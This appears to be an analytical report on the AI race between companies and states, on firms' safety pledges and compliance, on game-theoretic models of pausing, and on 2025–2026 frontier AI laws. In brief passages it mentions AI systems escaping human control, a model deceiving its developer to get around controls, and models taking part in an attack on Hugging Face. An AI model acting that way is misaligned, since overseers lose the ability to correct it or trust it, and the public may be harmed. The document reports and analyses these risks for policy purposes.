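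The first makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead, as in the 2013 model. If a rival caught up, Anthropic would keep its basic protections but would no longer promise to wait for stronger ones.

The new version also reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic previously needed evidence that a rival was careless before it could lower its standards, whereas now it needs evidence that its rivals are careful, or far behind, before it has to raise them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, in which case it will use its own judgment. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

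### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Teams in the 2013 model can face the same competitive pressure even when they hardly care about winning.

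The company also gives practical reasons. It had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous thresholds, but the US government shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and the tests were too ambiguous to support a strong public case. Some of the safeguards in its old policy might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

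Anthropic weakened the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It did so because it expected that it might face that choice, saying the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought it better to break a commitment openly than silently. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They argued that a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which might have led others to act. They thought that admitting to high risk in a report while releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

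Williams and Freund changed their minds after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it formally and used its competitor clause later. Relying on the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if this was untrue. Williams and Freund preferred an open change, with new public reports on risk. But they say Anthropic still largely grades its own work, could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, and should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument.

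Williams and Freund had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. If its competitors thought the same, the old pledge gave them little reason to slow down, and dropping it changed little. However, Williams and Freund say that many people had taken the pledge to be binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Those people now have less reason to trust its next promise, which matters in an assurance game because each player cooperates only if it expects the others to.

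Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Competitor clauses had already spread. Anthropic broadened its clause in 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their versions of the argument in early 2025. This order suggests that the influence Anthropic hoped would raise standards can also lower them, though it does not prove that the other companies copied Anthropic.

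### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed study of the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

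The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41. On one of the 30 questions, companies earned credit almost directly for membership, but this explains only about 3 points of the 33-point difference.

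Companies did best on promises that suited their business or required little of them. All 16 published information about what their models could do, which also helped advertise the models. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produced either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, and only those two had tested for every risk named in the commitments.

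Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven got zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports are consistent with 17.) Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company that got zero may still have protected its weights and had good reasons to keep its security secret. The study also cannot show how much of the good behaviour was due to the commitments, because it did not measure what companies were doing before they signed.

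Public documents also may not show how much time a company spends on testing. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, which reports safety results, about three weeks later. Google described the release as experimental, but early users could not check the results before deciding whether to trust the model.

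The Future of Life Institute's index covers a longer period and relies more on expert judgment. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's overall score as 2.66, OpenAI's as 2.28 and Google DeepMind's as 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. These are some of the grades that the Future of Life Institute published:

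| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and Stuart Russell, one of the seven experts, had signed it, so the panel was not neutral about whether companies should slow down. The experts' individual grades are also confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

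In the index's main finding about pledges, the experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Russell went further, saying that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is stronger than what the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI say, which leave room for such a release if a competitor is careless enough but still promise some safeguards whatever rivals do.

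## 2023 to mid-2026: the case for racing and the case against it

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because it expected the least careful companies to set the pace if it stopped. A company can reason this way and still wish there were no race. Some companies, investors and officials go further and argue that racing is better for the public, or for their country, than slowing down together. If they are right, cooperation would be a mistake even where it was possible.

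### Benefits sooner and power divided

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their opponents' argument that people would be better off having AGI earlier, because AGI that did what people intended could cure diseases, counteract ageing and speed up economic growth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast that continued scaling would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Competition helps to deliver such gains because a company with rivals has to keep improving its products and cutting its prices.

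Competition can also keep power divided. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that the few people who controlled a militarily decisive AI system would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of their country, making a coup far more likely. Several labs that can check one another look safer than the monopoly that one reader of the 2013 model hoped for.

The share of AI's benefits lost to a delay depends on how long those benefits would last. If they would last a century, waiting a year gives up about 1 per cent of them, so the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing them all in a catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. But a person who dies that year of a disease AI could have cured loses far more than 1 per cent, and a delay that does not make AI safer has no benefit to offset that loss.

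The argument about power has a different weakness, which is that competition divides power only while nobody wins. A race for a decisive advantage would end in the monopoly that competition was supposed to prevent. AI may advance too gradually for anyone to gain such an advantage. Competition would then remain a useful check, but a country would also have much less to fear from coming second.

### Leading in order to be careful

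Anthropic argues that it should stay near the front because others copy a leader's safeguards and ignore those of a company that has fallen behind. Safety research may also depend on having the best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons: methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones, and a strong enough system could do some of the research itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to states in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it when necessary, for example by doing extra safety work while AI was rapidly improving itself.

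A lead helps only if the developer is willing to use it to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system is within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can show that its next system will fall outside that range, but this is useful only if the developer can stop. A company that is three months ahead can stop for about three months before it loses its lead. Anthropic's 2026 policy likewise ties a delay to the company's lead.

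Racing also shortens the time available for research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before they face a more dangerous one.

AI systems might make up for the lost time by doing a lot of safety research quickly, but competitors would have to assign them to that work instead of to building better models. OpenAI's record is discouraging. In 2023 it planned to build an automated researcher to help align more powerful systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and reportedly never gave the team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised.

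The argument from influence has better evidence behind it, because other companies did adopt safeguards like Anthropic's, though none that required a long delay.

A careful developer can also influence others by giving away its safety methods. Rendall and his co-authors give the example of the permissive action link, a lock that hinders unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared information about it with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both. Similarly, no state gains from a rival losing control of its AI.

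### If a rival state would win

Many American advocates of racing cite China as the strongest reason. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* calls Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk". Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title.

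Dario Amodei shares this view and also supports binding safety rules at home. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compared a country with powerful AI facing one without it to marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Amodei's June 2026 essay proposed that democracies share supply chains, deny them to adversaries and tighten controls on chip exports. Under this plan, the United States would keep its lead partly by slowing China down, which could give American companies more time for precautions.

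Katzke and Futerman oppose a race, but they give an example that shows why the argument for racing is hard to dismiss. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It believes that going ahead carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control and causing human extinction. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk.

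In the same example, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to below 10 to make holding back the safer choice for Washington. A smaller reduction would be enough for a government that thought Chinese dominance would be less bad than extinction.

Rendall and colleagues raise further objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it, and then to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable harm. It also requires Washington to use its victory to make AI safe, although they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human goals. They also warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States.

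### What is known about China's aims

The argument that China would otherwise win the race assumes that China is trying to win it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), seven years after he and Cave warned about race rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no support for the assumption in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry.

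Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the US government consistently acts as if it were in a race, because it has repeatedly loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba. The Chinese company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is not a state programme, but US companies were also pursuing such systems before their government began to speak of a race.

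Public evidence cannot rule out that China's government has secretly decided to race, though a project that needed enormous data centres would be hard to hide for long. The evidence weakens the claim that China will race whatever the United States does. It is less useful for predicting what China would do if it thought the United States was about to win.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that, if these assumptions are true, a race threatens the security it is meant to protect.

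The earliest danger is war. Superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it could defeat that country's ability to retaliate. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. It could try to hide its own project, but the energy use, construction and supply chains would reveal it. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, and the United States would then have no lead to use for safety work. The conditions that allowed Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" would therefore also give China the most reason to attack.

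Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which the two countries could already fight over, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible are unlikely to attack, but they also have little reason to race.

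Even a project that avoided war could lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, because if it improved slowly, rivals would catch up or stop it. A sudden improvement would leave little time to replace control methods designed for weaker systems, and a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's.

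If the system stayed under control, a secret and hurried project with little democratic oversight would have given a few people power over their own country. That would make a coup more likely, and a coup could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

This argument applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because American companies are already trying to build much more powerful systems for commercial reasons.

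### How much trust a state would need

Defenders of racing between states usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with that game and change its payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows one state's payoffs at each stage, with Katzke and Futerman's numbers for comparison. The last column gives the minimum probability that the state must assign to its rival holding back for holding back to be its own better choice.

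| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing always pays more |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing always pays more |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing never pays less |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |
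| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

Besides AI with the wrong goals, the risks in the second row include four others listed by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: someone misusing AI that works as intended, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and people gradually handing control to AI because competition rewards it. Technical safety research cannot remove these four by itself, and the laws and agreements that might do so take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no probabilities, but as an illustration, if each of the five risks had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23 per cent.

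Opponents of racing doubt that the winner could dominate, because a small lead may not be enough. For example, a state whose AI is at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals can also stay close by stealing a model or training their own on its answers. People generally place AI companies at step two or three on a five-step security scale, and only the fifth step would stop a determined attack by a leading state.

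In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the next change, which raises the payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 5, makes the game an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the higher payoff by the benefits of cooperation and perhaps deterrence. A critic who doubts that two hostile states can cooperate would leave it at 3 and see little reason to stop racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that no such certainty exists, and that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too.

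In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival won't race, so even poor verification might be enough. They also suggest that two states could trust each other once each had shown that it was rational. But in an assurance game, two rational states will both race if each expects the other to, so each would still need evidence of what the other was doing.

Collecting that evidence can be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not part of the wider economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can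 see.

Monitoring by satellite is one of the weaker steps in Rendall and colleagues' argument, because satellite images can show where a data centre is but not whether it is training a commercial model or a superintelligence. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

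### A model in which states choose to pause

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit in a May 2026 preprint that models two states. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs both states *C*, which can be much larger than 1. Someone who believes it is "better dead than Red" would prefer a disaster to defeat, and so would put *C* below zero when *W* is 1.

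A state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 but is slower. Luck, which the model calls technological uncertainty (σ), also helps to decide the winner. If *r* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, then:

- A state does better by pausing, if its rival also pauses, when *C* is at least *W*(1 − *e*⁻ᴮ)*r*/(1 − *s*) − 1.
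- It does better by pausing even against a rival that races when *C* is at least *sW*(*e*ᴮ − 1)*r*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

In these formulas *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the enmity of the 2013 model.

When *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and *C* is 3, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. But if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing 3 instead of gaining 1, so its expected payoff is only 0.33.

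| One state's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

This is an assurance game. Each state prefers to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause. Racing would be better whatever the rival did if *C* were below 1.59, and pausing would be if *C* were above 8.86. Selfish states can therefore choose a moratorium, but they also need to trust each other unless they see disaster as almost nine times as bad as winning is good.

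A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to 0.81 and 5.91. Raising σ to 0.2 instead reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then does less to secure a win.

### When closing the gap raises the danger

The model can also show what happens when a state that is behind starts to catch up. With the original numbers, the formulas give these results for different leads:

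| Leader's advantage | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

Suppose *C* is 2. A leader that is 0.2 ahead is confident enough to pause, even though the follower races. The chance of disaster is about 6 per cent, because the follower's carelessness matters only if it wins. If the follower halves the gap, the leader no longer feels safe and races too, which raises the chance of disaster to 15 per cent. If the follower catches up completely, both could agree to pause, since neither would be behind, but they could also both keep racing.

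This gives some support to the export controls Amodei favors. If they widened a narrow American lead, they could make the leader more careful. But the model leaves out war, and by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a growing American lead might provoke China to attack.

The model also assumes that both states put the same value on *C*, so it does not cover a case in which one is much more afraid than the other. If equally capable states put *C* at 3 and 1, the less fearful one would race and the other would follow. The 15 per cent risk is another assumption, loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Under a pause in the model, one of the two states still builds superintelligence and wins, but does so safely. An indefinite ban, under which neither state wins, would have different payoffs.

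Roussel and colleagues believe that states are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. They cite the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But most of their evidence of government action comes from 2023 and 2024, before the United States adopted a plan to win the race. Two of the seven co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote this paper and both papers with Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the three are not fully independent of each other.

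### The threat of sabotage

No government stands above the United States and China to punish either for racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes that the two could punish each other. If one state tried to build superintelligence and dominate the rest, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

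MAIM would work like the penalty in the two-lab game, except that rivals would impose it instead of a regulator. Its advantage is that it doesn't require goodwill or a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time for safety research and negotiations, but they have serious doubts about it.

One problem is that the milder forms of attack may stop working. States would protect important projects much better than companies protect theirs today, and AI could find and repair weaknesses in their defences. If sabotage and cyberattacks failed, only missile strikes would be left. A state might then have to choose between accepting its rival's victory and attacking a nuclear power. The threat would not deter a rival that doubted the state would attack.

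MAIM also relies on each side knowing what the other is doing and fearing the same things. By the time of mutual assured destruction, everyone knew what nuclear weapons did, but nobody knows which AI system would be decisive or how close a rival is to building it. A government that ignored the threat could provoke an attack it did not expect, and one that misread an ordinary training run could bomb a harmless data centre.

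Even if a threat succeeded, its effect might not last. Attacks on large data centres would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or making better chips, and developers may eventually be able to train advanced AI without such large facilities. A long stand-off could also encourage each state to build AI that is good at gaining power over an adversary, and such AI might be harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not decide whether deterrence or an open race carried the higher risk of nuclear war.

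## 2025 and 2026: laws that require disclosure and audits

Governments can make binding rules for AI companies, whereas rival states have no government above them. In September 2025 California passed the first American safety law for frontier developers, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's AI Act had already set duties for companies that make general-purpose models. None of these laws limits how fast a company can develop AI, but they could still slow a race if they imposed the same costs on every rival and exposed and punished companies that neglect safety.

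### What each law requires

The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California's came first, and its text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). California's law applies to developers of general models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

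SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control.

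| Law | Who is covered | What they must publish or report | Who checks | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents within 15 days | State emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
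| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI; developers take part voluntarily | Nothing, for developers that stay out | Verification organisations certified by the state | None for developers that stay out | January 2027, with certification by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration with the state | State registry | No fine on developers | Signed September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but incidents within 72 hours; also a statement of ownership | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
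| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As New York, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Independent auditor every year, state emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Ownership statements January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; extra duties for the most capable, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ calculations | Technical documents and a summary of training data; for the most capable, also serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |

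The EU gave models that were already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

### The same cost for every rival

In the two-lab game, a penalty on only one lab made that lab slow down while the other raced. To avoid this, a law has to apply the same requirements to every serious competitor.

The state laws can apply to companies based elsewhere in the United States. The RAISE Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. A company that moves its headquarters to Texas is therefore still covered if it keeps serving its models to customers in New York. But the laws don't cover a Chinese lab that does no business in these states, even if it competes with American labs everywhere else.

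SB 53 can hold companies to different standards, because it makes each one follow its own framework without setting a minimum level of safety. Suppose lab A promises to have three outside teams test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and lab B promises to consider outside tests where appropriate. If both release a model after a single test, only A has broken the law. The more careful promise therefore carries more legal risk, which gives A a reason to make its promise as vague as B's.

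A can do this legally if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not forbid competitor clauses, and it would not forbid a change like the one Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. The EU's approach is stronger in this respect because it requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks regardless of their own policies. However, the companies and the Commission may disagree about how much reduction is enough.

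Federal action could change every developer's obligations. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it. SB 53 provides that federal law takes precedence over it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so the same company could have different duties for different customers.

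The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a company comply with a federal law instead, but only if the state finds that the federal law has equivalent requirements for incident reports and independent audits. California and New York allow a similar substitution, but only for incident reports.

### Making neglect visible

Disclosure can let a careful company charge more for well-tested models and reassure it that its rivals are taking precautions too. Both effects require the information to be true and to reach the people who need it.

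All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an outsider without access to the company may not be able to tell when a statement is false. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the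 developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer still chooses its auditor and can restrict what the auditor copies or takes away. The state is entitled to see only a redacted version of the report. The audit also tests compliance, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

Auditors may also depend on developers for free access to models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the role of OpenAI's models in an attack on the software platform Hugging Face in 2026. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which the company provided free. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor that can't afford that much access needs the developer or another funder to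 cover it.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry for them, with standards of independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a higher tier of auditors, which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as "effectively super-auditors". They could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum.

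Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* explains that the SB 813 scheme is voluntary. The use of outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a careless company can decline both. It would lose business by declining if large customers or insurers insisted on an assessment, but the law does not require them to.

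Incident reports would be the most direct evidence of neglect, but the laws define an incident narrowly. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death, injury, or a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts without such harm, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader, but lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final changes. As a result, developers can leave many near misses unreported, even though these could warn the whole industry before anyone is hurt.

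The states also keep the reports they receive confidential. They will publish anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Labs will not learn from these figures which of their rivals are careless, though companies have good reasons to want security failures kept secret.

### Employees who report a danger

An employee may know that a company skipped a test long before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also let them report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation and share the reports with directors every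 quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

An employee who sues under this protection only has to show that reporting the danger probably contributed to a punishment, such as being fired. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The employee can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and for legal fees after winning.

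SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices a danger may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations. SB 53's protection also does not cover disclosures to the press.

Illinois has similar rules against retaliation, but its act gives employees no new right to sue, and retaliation is not among the violations that can lead to the large fines. Employees there have to rely on the state's existing Whistleblower Act. The amended New York act has no whistleblower section. The EU's general directive on whistleblowers covers breaches of the AI Act.

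### Whether the fines outweigh the gains

As in the two-lab game, the average penalty has to exceed what a company gains by racing in order to deter it. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $17 billion, or $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, its sales would match the largest California fine in about eight minutes and the largest New York or Illinois fine in 23 minutes. The penalty for failing to file an ownership statement in New York or Illinois is $1,000 a day, which is less than Anthropic's sales in half a second.

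Suppose that skipping a safety test lets such a company release a model a week early and raises its sales that week by 1 per cent, or about $13 million. If the state catches one violation in four and imposes the maximum fine of $3 million, the average penalty per violation is $750,000. Even if only a tenth of the extra sales were profit, the company would gain $1.3 million, which is more than the average penalty.

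New York originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a company's first violation and $30 million for each later one, but an amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California had also cut its maximum fine from $10 million. Restoring New York's $30 million fine would raise the average penalty in the example to $7.5 million, which would deter the company if profit made up less than about 58 per cent of the extra sales.

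EU fines depend on a company's turnover in the previous financial year, so they lag behind its growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $9 billion only at the end of 2025, so a fine in 2026 could be at most about $270 million. With a one in four chance of being caught, the average fine would be $67 million, easily enough to deter the shortcut in the example. A fine that size would not deter a shortcut that raised sales by a tenth, or $1.7 billion, over a whole quarter, unless very little of that was profit.

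These comparisons leave out other consequences of being caught. A company might pay fines for several violations, lose customers, or face lawsuits from people it harmed. A public finding that it had misled the state would also be awkward for a company selling shares. But the state fines alone are too small to make a frontier developer give up a valuable lead, and a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

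### Small companies and open models

Technology associations opposed both SB 53 and SB 813. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

A common objection to such laws is that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A $400,000 outside audit would take 8 per cent of annual revenue at a company with $5 million in sales, but less than 0.1 per cent at one with $500 million. A law that imposes the same costs on every company can therefore protect large companies from competition.

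California's legislature responded by exempting most small companies, and listed "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims. A developer below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must report serious incidents, but it needs to publish only basic information about the model, such as its intended uses and restrictions. SB 53's large fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company would not face them for failing to report an incident.

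Under these exemptions, a new lab could raise billions from investors and train a model as powerful as Anthropic's, but avoid most of the duties because its revenue was still low. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

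Developers of open models, which anyone can download, cannot withdraw a model after people have copied it, and they may never learn how people use it. The state laws make no exception for them, since publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. But the time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it, so they don't have to monitor every copy. The EU exempts all but the most capable open models from some of its paperwork.

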